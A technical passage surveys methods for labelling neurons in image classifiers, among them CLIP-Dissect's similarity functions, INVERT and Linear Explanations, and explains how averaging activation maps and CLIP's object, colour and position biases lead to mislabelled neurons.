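The method can also use other forms of pooling, and Oikarinen and Weng used max pooling when they compared their labels with human labels in the early layers of ResNet-152. They name the loss of position as the method's main limitation, and it causes errors on low-level concepts.

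### Four similarity functions

The simplest function is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and the word's column $P_c$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(c, k) = \frac{P_c \cdot q_k}{\lVert P_c \rVert\, \lVert q_k \rVert}$$

It uses every image. Oikarinen and Weng found that it performs poorly, probably because the many images that barely activate the neuron have too much weight.

Rank reorder uses only the order in which CLIP ranks the images. It rearranges the neuron's responses into that order, giving a new vector $q'_k$, and measures how far the responses have moved:

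$$\mathrm{sim}(c, k) = -\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p$$

Suppose a neuron's responses to three images are 5, 2 and 1, and CLIP ranks the second image highest for a word, then the first, then the third. Rearranging the responses to match CLIP's ranking gives 2, 5 and 1. With $p = 3$, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, the similarity is $-(3^3 + 3^3)^{1/3} \approx -3.8$. If CLIP's ranking for a word matches the order of the neuron's responses, the similarity is 0, the maximum. In their tests, they applied the function to the top 5% of each neuron's images.

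WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, needs probabilities instead of raw scores. For each image, CLIP's scores pass through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1 over the whole word list:

$$p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{a P_{i,c}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{a P_{i,c'}}}$$

The constant $a$ sets how strongly the best-fitting words dominate. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a higher probability for one word leaves less for the others. For a photograph of a zebra, "zebra" and "stripes" cannot both have a probability near 1, although both are in the image.

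WPMI then takes the neuron's set of top images $B_k$ and computes

$$\mathrm{WPMI}(c, k) = \log p(c \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(c), \qquad p(c \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(c \mid x_i)$$

The first term is high when the word fits all the top images. The second term lowers the score of words that would fit the top images of any neuron, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Oikarinen and Weng used 28 top images, $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$.

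### Deriving SoftWPMI

WPMI treats the 28th image as fully relevant and the 29th as irrelevant, and it uses the same cut-off for every neuron. SoftWPMI replaces the cut-off with a degree of membership for each image.

The derivation starts by rewriting WPMI's product so that it runs over the whole probing set. Let $X_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ belongs in $B_k$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$p(c \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in D} p(c \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

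because an image outside the set contributes a factor of 1. Now suppose that membership is uncertain, and that image $x_i$ belongs in the set with probability $m_i$. Its factor is $p(c \mid x_i)$ with probability $m_i$ and 1 otherwise, so on average it is

$$m_i\, p(c \mid x_i) + (1 - m_i) = 1 + m_i\,\bigl(p(c \mid x_i) - 1\bigr)$$

If the memberships are independent of one another, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Taking logarithms gives the first term of SoftWPMI:

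$$\sum_{x_i \in D} \log\Bigl(1 + m_i\,\bigl(p(c \mid x_i) - 1\bigr)\Bigr)$$

When every $m_i$ is 0 or 1, this is the first term of WPMI. The independence assumption is more convenient than realistic, because if one zebra photograph belongs in a neuron's set, others probably do too.

Oikarinen and Weng set $m_i$ by rank. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its 100th, and is 0 for the rest. They also set $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

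For example, three images might have memberships of 0.998, 0.98 and 0.97. CLIP might give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for "zebra", and 0.3 each for "stripes".

| Membership | "Zebra": probability | "Zebra": factor | "Stripes": probability | "Stripes": factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.3 | 0.301 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.3 | 0.314 |
| 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.418 | 0.3 | 0.321 |
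| Product | | 0.128 | | 0.030 |
| Logarithm of product | | −2.06 | | −3.49 |

"Zebra" wins on the first term, because −2.06 is the higher number.

The small differences between the memberships matter when the probabilities are small. With 20,000 words, the average probability is 0.00005. In WPMI, one image with that probability subtracts 9.9 from the score, and there is no limit to how much a single image can subtract. In SoftWPMI, the factor can never fall below $1 - m_i$, so the top image can subtract at most 6.2 and the 100th at most 3.5. A few images that don't show a concept therefore cannot rule that concept out. For very small probabilities, a given increase also raises the score about 15 times as much on the top image as on the 100th.

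### What the second term corrects

Some words fit the top images of many neurons, and the first term alone would give them to neurons that respond to something more particular. SoftWPMI estimates how common a word is by averaging its product over all $K$ neurons in the layer. If $E_k(c)$ is the product for neuron $k$ (0.128 for "zebra" in the example), then with $\lambda = 1$ the full score is

$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}(c, k) = \log \frac{E_k(c)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E_j(c)}$$

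A word that fits every neuron's images equally well has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0. To continue the example, suppose the average product across the layer is 0.08 for "zebra" and 0.01 for "stripes", as it might be if many neurons responded to zebras. The ratios are then 1.6 and 3.0, the scores are 0.47 and 1.11, and the label changes to "stripes".

The label therefore depends on the other neurons in the layer, and the same neuron with the same top images could get a different label in another layer. The score also measures how distinctive a word is for the neuron, not how well it fits, so a word that fits the images only moderately can score high if it fits other neurons' images worse.

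### The test that favoured SoftWPMI

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the output neurons of ResNet-50, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. They used each function to choose a label from the 1,000 class names and repeated the test with four probing sets, including CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Similarity function | Correct with ImageNet images | Correct with CIFAR-100 images | Average over four probing sets |
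|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 23.8% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 46.2% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI leads WPMI by 22 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where few images show the right class, and by 23 on Broden, but by only 8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet validation set contains 50 images of each class, so at least half of any output neuron's top 100 images show other classes, which makes SoftWPMI's result there more impressive than it may look.

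When the labels were chosen from 20,000 common words instead, the gap almost closed. SoftWPMI's labels averaged 0.453 and WPMI's 0.448 on a scale of how close two phrases are in meaning, and WPMI was slightly ahead on ImageNet images. Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's settings based on results for output neurons of the same network, so those neurons are not an independent test. An output neuron also gives only one number per image, so the comparison doesn't test how averaging affects the maps of a convolutional layer.

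### Speed, free choice of words and unseen concepts

CLIP-Dissect labelled all 3,904 neurons in the five ResNet-50 layers in 3 minutes 50 seconds on one graphics card. On the same hardware, Network Dissection took more than 4 hours and compositional explanations took well over 14 hours. MILAN, a captioning network trained on human descriptions of neurons' top images, took 55 minutes. CLIP-Dissect is faster because it compares one number per image instead of pixel masks, and because it can reuse the matrix $P$ for every neuron.

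Users can change the concepts by editing a text file. The entries can be phrases, and Oikarinen and Weng tried generating them automatically. For each neuron, they took the 100 best single words, joined them in pairs and scored every pair as a new concept. They call the results promising but inconsistent, and the search is slow.

An unrestricted word list can also produce labels that describe nothing visible. Yan and colleagues labelled ResNet-50 neurons 100 times with CLIP-Dissect and 100 times with Network Dissection, drawing a new random sample of the probing images each time. CLIP-Dissect returned abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", and its labels varied more between samples. They suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses location. The word lists probably matter too, since Broden contains only things that people can point to in an image, while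 a list of common English words contains many near-synonyms, and a label can switch between them.

CLIP-Dissect can also name a concept that no probing image shows. Using only images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it identified the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog output neurons and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird output neurons. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept with no pixels in the probing set always has an IoU of 0.

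A random guess among 118 breeds would be right less than 1% of the time, so CLIP and the network must respond similarly to much more than the objects in the pictures. For example, both may respond to colours or backgrounds that pictures of dolphins share with pictures of herons. But most of the labels in this test were wrong, and a user would have trouble telling which, because the top images show no dog or bird to compare with the label. The ability to label neurons from images that don't show the labelled object is more useful as evidence about CLIP than as a reason to choose a poor probing set.

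### INVERT

Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, also reduces each activation map to one number, by default its mean. Its concept scores come from human labels for whole images, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. No second model's mistakes can affect the neuron labels, but people have to label the images.

The similarity measure is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random image with the concept produces a higher response than a random image without it:

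$$\mathrm{AUC}(f, c) = \frac{\bigl|\{(x, y) : c(x) = 0,\ c(y) = 1,\ f(x) < f(y)\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{x : c(x) = 0\}\bigr| \cdot \bigl|\{y : c(y) = 1\}\bigr|}$$

A neuron that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a neuron unrelated to the concept has one of about 0.5. AUC is based on the ranking of all the images by activation, so it needs no threshold.

AUC can give two labels the same score even when one describes the neuron better. In the earlier toy example with six images, suppose the neuron's responses are 0.9 for the first dog, 0.7 for the cat, 0.8 for the second dog, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the bear, monkey and flamingo. For "pet", all nine pairs of a pet and a non-pet image are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. For "dog", all eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is also 1, even though the neuron responds almost as strongly to the cat. IoU would be higher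 for "pet" than for "dog".

In practice this favours narrow labels, so Bykov and colleagues let the user set the minimum share of images a label must cover. They combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, using the same kind of beam search as Mu and Andreas. Their concepts were ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the narrowest of three labels was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of images and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 0.5%, the label became "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup", with an AUC of 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it became "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", with an AUC of 0.82. Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision, and the user must decide which label is most helpful.

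Broader labels also have a statistical advantage, because Yan and colleagues' error formula for AUC gives a smaller margin for more common concepts. For 1,473 single concepts and 50,000 images, it guarantees that the chosen label's AUC is within 0.21 of the best label's if every concept applies to 1% of images. If each applies to only 0.1%, as a single ImageNet class does, the margin is 0.66. That is too wide to rule out a useless label, which has an AUC of 0.5 when the maximum is 1.

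INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether a neuron's responses to images with and without the concept differ by more than expected by chance. Bykov and colleagues added it because mask methods often accept labels with very small IoU scores. The test is designed for a concept chosen in advance, but INVERT picks the best of many. Even if a neuron responded at random, about 74 of the 1,473 single concepts would pass the test at the usual 5% level, so a small p-value for the chosen concept is weak evidence.

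Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons whose true labels they knew.

| Network | Type of output | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Map | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | Map | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | One number | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | One number | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | One number | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The large differences come from networks that output one number per image. Network Dissection was bound to do badly on these because it had no map to compare with the masks, and the masks in this test were only rectangles around the objects. The first two networks output a map, which INVERT reduced to its maximum. INVERT did as well as Network Dissection or slightly better on them, so pooling did not worsen its results when the concepts were whole objects with reliable labels. Neither network was tested on colours,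 textures or parts.

Adding a concept requires labelled images but no outlines. INVERT first labelled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that networks trained on ImageNet tend to respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with random Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron also contributes strongly to the network's score for "carton", so a watermark can make the network more likely to report a cardboard box. Researchers relying on the original label would have missed this effect.

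### Linear Explanations

CLIP-Dissect uses only 100 images per neuron. To measure how much that leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on every ImageNet validation image. The top 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on average, ranging from 0.3% in the first convolution to 2.0% in Layer 4. Although this exceeds their 0.2% share of the images, a label based on them gives little information about what the neuron does on the others.

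Their alternative describes a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its average response to any image:

$$s(x) = w_1\, p(c_1 \mid x) + w_2\, p(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

The probabilities come either from existing image labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP learned to score each word separately, so "zebra" and "stripes" can both have a probability near 1 for the same image. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted its scores with two constants, chosen to make the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible.

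A program then finds the weights in two stages. It first fits all the concepts at once on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Next, it builds a short formula one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the neuron's real responses by at least 0.02. Formulas for Layer 4 contain between four and five concepts on average, and the program takes about 4 seconds per neuron.

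One Layer 4 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and its formula begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. It also responds to dogs at lower activations, which methods based on top images miss. For another neuron, the formula based on image labels includes coral reef, coelenterate (a group that includes jellyfish), digital clock and fish. The SigLIP formula, which draws on a larger vocabulary, includes fluorescent, diving, aquarium, darkness and digital clock. "Fluorescent" and "darkness" suggest that reefs and clocks share bright colours against a dark background. The label-based formula alone could easily make this neuron look polysemantic.

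Oikarinen and Weng tested the formulas by predicting responses to 10,000 images they had not used for fitting. In Layer 4, the correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.38 for the SigLIP formulas and 0.29 for the label-based ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Part of the SigLIP formulas' lead may come from using a second SigLIP model to make the predictions. With a CLIP model instead, the correlation fell to 0.30 for the SigLIP formulas and 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect.

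A stricter test replaced each neuron's real responses with the predicted ones while the network was running. The SigLIP formulas scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average response and 1 means no change to the network's error. That is over three times CLIP-Dissect's score, but most of each neuron's contribution remains unexplained.

There is a good argument for using the mean in Layer 4 of a ResNet, because the network averages each Layer 4 map before it computes the class scores, so the position of a response doesn't affect the output. In earlier layers, position does affect what the network computes next, and Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method explains those layers less well. They point out that the same fitting would work on pixels, using Broden's masks or an open-vocabulary segmentation model, but would take much more computation.

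### Pooled methods in 2025 and 2026

CLIP-Dissect works poorly on images unlike those CLIP learned from, such as medical images. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to breast X-rays by replacing CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, which other researchers had trained on mammograms and radiology reports. They worked with two radiologists to compile a list of 763 concepts, 369 about mammography and the rest everyday words. They left the rest of the procedure unchanged. It still averages the maps, scores concepts with SoftWPMI and, in the main experiments, uses the top 100 images.

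They labelled three convolutional layers in each of two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one trained further on mammograms. As one would expect, the second network matched more concepts, most of them about mammography. However, the main comparison changed the labelling model along with the network. The ImageNet network was paired with a text model that had not been trained to match its images, so the labels may account for some of its weaker result. For the mammography network, the labelling model contained the network being studied, so any errors in what that network had learned could carry over into the labels.

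Individual neurons give more direct evidence. For one neuron in the last layer, the five best concepts all contained the word "calcification", and the top five images all showed calcifications, which are small bright specks that can be a sign of cancer. Averaging therefore does not always hide a small, local pattern.

For another neuron, four of the five best concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five highest-ranked images contained one. Salahuddin and colleagues found this neuron with a probing set of only 84 images, half of them with implants, and counted all 84 as top images. Every neuron therefore had the same top images, so labels could differ between neurons only because of the order of those images.

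The method also remains in use because it is fast. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to label 65,536 neurons in a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a model's activations using many neurons, only a few of which are active at once. They also used the similarity score to measure how interpretable each neuron is. The labels included 96% of Broden's 1,197 concepts but only 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder fails to represent many concepts. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that many common words describe nothing an image could show.

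Newer methods change other parts of the procedure but still reduce a neuron's response to each image to one number. Ji and colleagues select the top images by that number and, like CLIP-Dissect, use CLIP to match them to a fixed word list, but they crop the images first. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts with ImageNet's class names, and a language model then proposes new concepts over ten rounds. An image generator makes five pictures of each concept, and the concept's score is the neuron's average response to them. For convolutional layers, LINE pools each activation map to one number before averaging.

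## What is lost when the activation map is averaged

An activation map records where in an image a neuron responds and how widely, and averaging discards both. A 4 by 4 map with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros has a mean of 1, and so does a map of sixteen ones. The first map shows a strong response in one small patch and the second shows a weak response everywhere, but a method that averages the maps treats them alike.

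The maximum separates these two maps, but it ignores how much of the image produced a response.

| 4 by 4 map | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One 16 in the top left corner | 1 | 16 |
| One 16 in the bottom right corner | 1 | 16 |
| Sixteen 1s | 1 | 1 |
| Sixteen 16s | 16 | 16 |
| Four 4s in a line | 1 | 4 |
| Four 4s in a square | 1 | 4 |

A method that kept both numbers would still confuse the top left with the bottom right, and a line with a square.

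Whether each map is summarised by its mean or its maximum also affects which images count as a neuron's top images. Each map in ResNet-50's Layer 1 has 3,136 values, so a single value of 100 raises the mean by only 0.03. An image that produces 0.04 at every position therefore ranks above an image with that one strong response if the mean is used, but below it if the maximum is used. For a neuron that detects something small, the top images by the mean may barely show its pattern.

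### Concepts that pooled responses cannot separate

Some information is missing whichever number a method uses. Let $q$ be the list of a neuron's pooled responses, one per image, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the scores of two concepts on the same images. If $s_a(x) = s_b(x)$ for every image $x$ that the method uses, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, s_a) = \mathrm{sim}(q, s_b)$$

for any similarity function, because the function receives the same inputs both times.

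For example, sixty images in a probing set might show fish in blue water, with no fish or water in any other image. The image-level labels for fish and water would then be identical, so INVERT would give both concepts the same score for every neuron. Masks can separate them. If water covers 8,000 pixels of each image, fish cover 2,000, and a neuron is active on 3,000 pixels, all of them water, its IoU is 3,000 / 8,000 = 0.375 for water and 0 for fish.

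CLIP's scores for two words rarely tie exactly, but a neuron can still get the wrong label. If CLIP scores "fish" slightly higher than "water" on all sixty images, a neuron that detects the water may get the label "fish". With SoftWPMI, two neurons in a layer that rank the images in the same order always get the same label, even if one responds to the fish and the other to the water.

Masks help distinguish two concepts only if the concepts occupy different pixels. If all the water in the images is blue and nothing else is, the masks for "blue" and "water" are identical. Only new images, such as one of a blue wall or a brown river, can separate the two concepts.

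### When pooling does little harm

Averaging the activation map discards little useful information when the concept fills the image. A kitchen detector responds to the room as a whole, and a close-up of gravel has much the same texture at every position.

Averaging also does little harm when the probing set shows the concept in many different contexts. If a stripe detector's top images include zebras, shirts, awnings and flags, "stripes" is a better label than "zebra" because it fits all of them. But the images that the method uses must themselves be varied. CLIP-Dissect usually uses 100 images, and for a stripe detector, half of them could be the 50 zebra photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

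That may be enough to produce the wrong label. Suppose that CLIP gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 on zebra photographs and 0.001 on striped shirts, and gives "stripes" a probability of 0.1 on both. If every image has a membership of 0.98, "stripes" scores higher than "zebra" on SoftWPMI's first term only if at least 49 of the top 100 images show striped shirts.

Images further down the ranking might be more varied. When Oikarinen and Weng looked beyond the top 0.1% of a neuron's images to the top 1% and 5%, they found many that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other low-level concepts fit these images better than labels for objects did. The lower-ranked images could help show that a supposed zebra detector responds to stripes in general.

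### Published errors in early layers

Oikarinen and Weng published CLIP-Dissect's labels for a selection of early neurons in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. In the first convolution, a neuron labelled "zebra" probably detects stripes, and another labelled "underwater" probably detects blue. They consider the worst error to be the label of a neuron that simply responds to white backgrounds, which the label missed entirely.

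The 7-pixel receptive field rules out both labels, because a patch that size is too small to show a zebra or to tell the sea from a blue wall.

CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled several colour detectors and identified a neuron in Layer 1 that responds to text. MILAN missed the text, even though it uses the neuron's activation map and CLIP-Dissect does not. Oikarinen and Weng chose which neurons to show, so these examples don't give an error rate.

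All these labels used the maximum instead of the mean, so that change did not eliminate the errors. Similar errors appear in ResNet-50's Layer 1, where Oikarinen and Weng apparently used the mean. Four neurons there got the label "snorkeling", although MILAN's descriptions of them mostly mention blue or green objects. One neuron got the label "stripes" and another got "zebra".

### What the human annotators saw

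The human annotators also wrote "underwater" for the blue neuron. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues collected these descriptions from online workers and used them to train MILAN (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). Each worker saw a neuron's top 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and had to summarise "everything shown inside the highlighted regions". *DeViL* (2023), which presents another captioning model trained on the same descriptions, confirms that the images were masked this way.

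The annotators therefore knew where the neuron was active and still made the same mistake as CLIP-Dissect, so the loss of location does not fully explain the error. The surroundings may have influenced them if they were partly visible, but a person shown only a patch of seawater could also reasonably describe it as "underwater".

MILAN makes a related mistake even though it receives the active regions. For one neuron, people described the highlighted areas as "the crowd", but MILAN described them as "athletes". Hernandez and colleagues list this as a failure in which the model describes the context instead of the region.

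### Three causes of the errors

Three problems can lead to a label like "zebra". The method may have discarded the location of the response, the probing set may rarely show the pattern without the object, or CLIP may score the object's name higher than the pattern's. These examples suggest that the first two problems need different remedies, though the wheel detector is hypothetical.

| Pattern and error | Would the active region help? | Would more varied images help? |
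|---|---|---|
| Blue, labelled "underwater" | Hardly, because the water is blue throughout | Yes, such as blue cars and walls |
| Stripes, labelled "zebra" | Somewhat, by removing the grass and sky | Yes, such as striped shirts and awnings |
| White background, missed | Yes, by removing the object in front | Somewhat, if the objects vary |
| Wheel, labelled "car" | Yes, by removing the rest of the car | Somewhat, but most wheels are on vehicles |

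CLIP's tendencies affect the label most when two words fit the images almost equally well. They can also make two words score almost equally when the difference between them is clear in the images, if CLIP's embedding barely reflects the pattern that the neuron detects.

### CLIP's bias towards objects

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, measured the bias towards objects in 98 models of CLIP's type. Their measure compares how strongly shared objects and shared attributes (such as colours) affect the similarity of two images:

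$$\mathrm{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(\mathrm{sim}^{+}_{o} - \mathrm{sim}^{-}_{o}\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(\mathrm{sim}^{+}_{a} - \mathrm{sim}^{-}_{a}\right)$$

Here $O$ is the set of objects and $A$ the set of attributes. $\mathrm{sim}^{+}_{o}$ is the average similarity between embeddings of images that share object $o$, and $\mathrm{sim}^{-}_{o}$ is the average for images that do not. For example, if sharing an object raises the similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.65 to 0.7, the result is 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. A positive number means objects have more influence than attributes.

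Most of the models had positive scores, though models trained on larger datasets were less biased. The bias arises because a caption is more likely to mention an object in the picture than an attribute in the picture. A caption for a photograph of a zebra will probably include "zebra" and may well leave out "striped". The cause is not that object words are more common, since attributes appear more often than objects overall in the captions of LAION-2B, a large training collection.

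To test this explanation, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on altered images of handwritten digits. Each model's captions always mentioned one factor, such as colour or thickness, and mentioned the others only some of the time. Each model became biased towards the factor that was always in its captions. In another experiment, adding more attributes to the captions reduced the bias towards objects.

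They found no clear relation between a model's object bias and its accuracy on attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too, so CLIP's bias towards zebras doesn't show that it can't recognise stripes. But in an attribute test the model chooses between attributes, whereas a labelling method with a general word list makes "stripes" compete with "zebra". A model could do well on the attribute test and still choose "zebra" when the list includes both.

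### Textures

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can match a texture when its surroundings change. They cut textures and shapes out of photographs, filled a shape with a texture, and asked which of three other images contained the same texture. For CLIP, they compared image embeddings directly and also trained a small network to extract only the texture information from the embedding.

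| Shape and background | CLIP embedding | CLIP with extraction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, black background | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Different shape, black background | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Same shape, textured background | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Different shape, textured background | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

When both the shape and the background differ, CLIP's raw embeddings do little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The extraction network raises the score to 0.78, so the embeddings do contain much of the texture information, but it affects their overall similarity less than the shape and background do.

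CLIP was better at recognising materials on realistic three-dimensional objects, but the pattern was similar. Its raw score was 0.68 when only the object changed and 0.42 when the background and lighting changed as well. The extraction network raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.54.

The score of 0.36 shows how easily other contents of an image can outweigh the texture in the embedding that CLIP-Dissect uses. It does not estimate how often CLIP would name a texture correctly, because these tests match images with images, while CLIP-Dissect matches images with words. The embedding of the word "striped" may pick out the texture better than another striped image does, since a word has no shape or background.

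### Colours and written words

A more specific explanation for the missed white-background detector may be that CLIP tends to name the colour of an object rather than that of a white, grey or black background. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, gave CLIP 440,000 synthetic images of a coloured shape on a plain background and asked it to choose a colour word. When a shape in red, blue or another chromatic colour appeared on a white, grey or black background, CLIP chose the shape's colour 91% of the time and the background's 6%. Even when asked explicitly for the background's colour, it was correct only 5% of the time.

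Arias and colleagues suggest that white, grey and black are so common as backgrounds that CLIP does not treat them as colours. If so, "white" would score poorly on the images that activate a white-background detector. The word list may also have contributed, because Oikarinen and Weng normally used single words, so the search could return "white" or "background" but not "white background".

The same experiments help explain the successful text label. Arias and colleagues also gave CLIP images of colour words printed in a different colour on a white background, such as "green" in red letters. CLIP gave the written word as the colour 81% of the time and the colour of the letters 17% of the time. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP even chose the made-up word "zarp" as a colour when it was printed in the image and listed among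 the options.

Written words have an unusually strong effect on CLIP's embeddings. Arias and colleagues found neurons inside CLIP that respond to any written word, whatever its meaning or colour. The text detector was therefore an easy case for CLIP, and its correct label is weak evidence that whole-image scores work for small patterns in general.

### Objects away from the centre

Pooling the neuron's map discards spatial information, and so does CLIP when it reduces each image to a single embedding. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested how CLIP handles objects away from the centre of an image. Each photograph showed an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, such as a pot and a chair. CLIP had to choose between the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) and an unrelated option.

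All 17 models did worse when the object was not on top of the furniture. Objects on top were usually near the centre of the image. The drops ranged from 17.5 to 56 percentage points. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 62.9% to 31.9%, and SigLIP from 97.1% to 69.6%. Models designed to recognise fine detail had the same problem.

Other things changed along with position in these photographs. For example, an object under a table may also be harder to see. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of objects onto textured backgrounds at a fixed size and varied only their position. Accuracy was still lower for objects away from the centre.

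Researchers traced the loss of information about objects near the edge of an image to pooling inside CLIP. Many versions of CLIP divide an image into patches, then pool the information from all the patches into one embedding. In the examples they examined, the patches still contained information about objects near the edge, but the embedding drew mostly on the centre. When a dog moved from the centre of a picture to the edge, "dog" was no longer among the concepts with the most weight in the embedding.

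Using the maximum activation instead of the average can solve only half of the problem of labelling neurons. It may correctly rank an image highly because of a small pattern in the corner, but CLIP's embedding of that image may contain little trace of the pattern.

### Parts of objects

Parts are harder to separate from their surroundings than textures are. Stripes appear on many kinds of object, but a car wheel usually appears with a car. A wheel detector and a car detector can therefore have nearly the same top images, and pooling makes the two neurons look alike. If CLIP scores "car" higher than "wheel" on those images, both neurons are likely to get the label "car".

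Masks make it easy to tell a wheel detector from a car detector. Suppose that the cars in the probing set cover 10,000 pixels and their wheels 1,000, and that a neuron is active on 800 pixels, all on cars and 700 of them on wheels. Its IoU is 700 / (800 + 1,000 − 700) = 0.64 for "wheel" and 800 / 10,000 = 0.08 for "car". Without masks, the method needs images that show one without the other, such as loose wheels or cars with their wheels hidden. Such images exist for wheels but are harder to find for a dog's muzzle or a bird's wing.

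Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence on parts in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method, SemanticLens, crops each top image to the region that matters to the neuron before passing it to a CLIP model. To score a label, they generated 40 images of the concept and measured the neuron's average response. A score of 1 means that no other concept in the set produced a higher response, and 0 means that none produced a lower one.

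With a set of 531 labels that includes parts such as "mug handle", SemanticLens scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than CLIP-Dissect on four of five networks. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helps with parts that occupy little of the image. However, the difference is small given that each score has a standard error of about 0.02, and the two methods also differ in how they choose words. With Broden's labels, which include parts, colours and textures, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on all five networks.

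### Mean against maximum

Dreyer and colleagues also compared the two forms of pooling directly, averaging the scores over five networks and three concept sets. With its best-performing CLIP model, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 using the maximum and 0.586 using the mean, while SemanticLens scored 0.537 and 0.542 respectively. These differences are far smaller than the standard errors of around 0.03. Adding a phrase such as "a photograph of a" before each concept had a larger effect on SemanticLens, raising its score from 0.497 to 0.542.

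The choice of pooling mattered more on VGG networks, where SemanticLens got worse with the maximum as it used more top images but stayed fairly stable with the mean. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that neurons in these networks are harder to interpret, so that additional images add noise.

The comparison covers only the final feature layer of each network. Maps in early layers have thousands of values, so the mean and the maximum can differ more in which images they rank highest. The scoring also can't reliably distinguish a detector for a part from a detector for the whole object. Generated pictures of cars usually include wheels, so a wheel detector responds to them, and the wrong label "car" can still score well.

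## Showing the labelling model only the active region

A wheel may take up a twentieth of a photograph of a car, so a model that describes the whole photograph will probably write "car" even if the neuron detects wheels. Several methods try to avoid this by using the activation map to find where the neuron responds in each top image and having a model describe only that region. Like Network Dissection, they turn each activation map into a region of the image, but they don't need masks for the concepts, so they can use an open vocabulary.

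These methods use position only after they have chosen the top images. They still rank images by a single number each, so they can miss images with a strong response in a small area. They can then mask or crop the top images to show only the active region. A related approach draws a circle around the region and leaves the rest of the image visible.

### A captioner trained on masked regions

MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, takes a neuron's top 15 images and marks the positions where the response is in the neuron's top 1%. Its labels are free text, so they aren't limited to a list of concepts.

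The captioner learned from human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, with three descriptions per neuron. Some descriptions include relations that a list of single words would miss, such as "two of the same object next to each other". People can also describe the same regions differently. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals".

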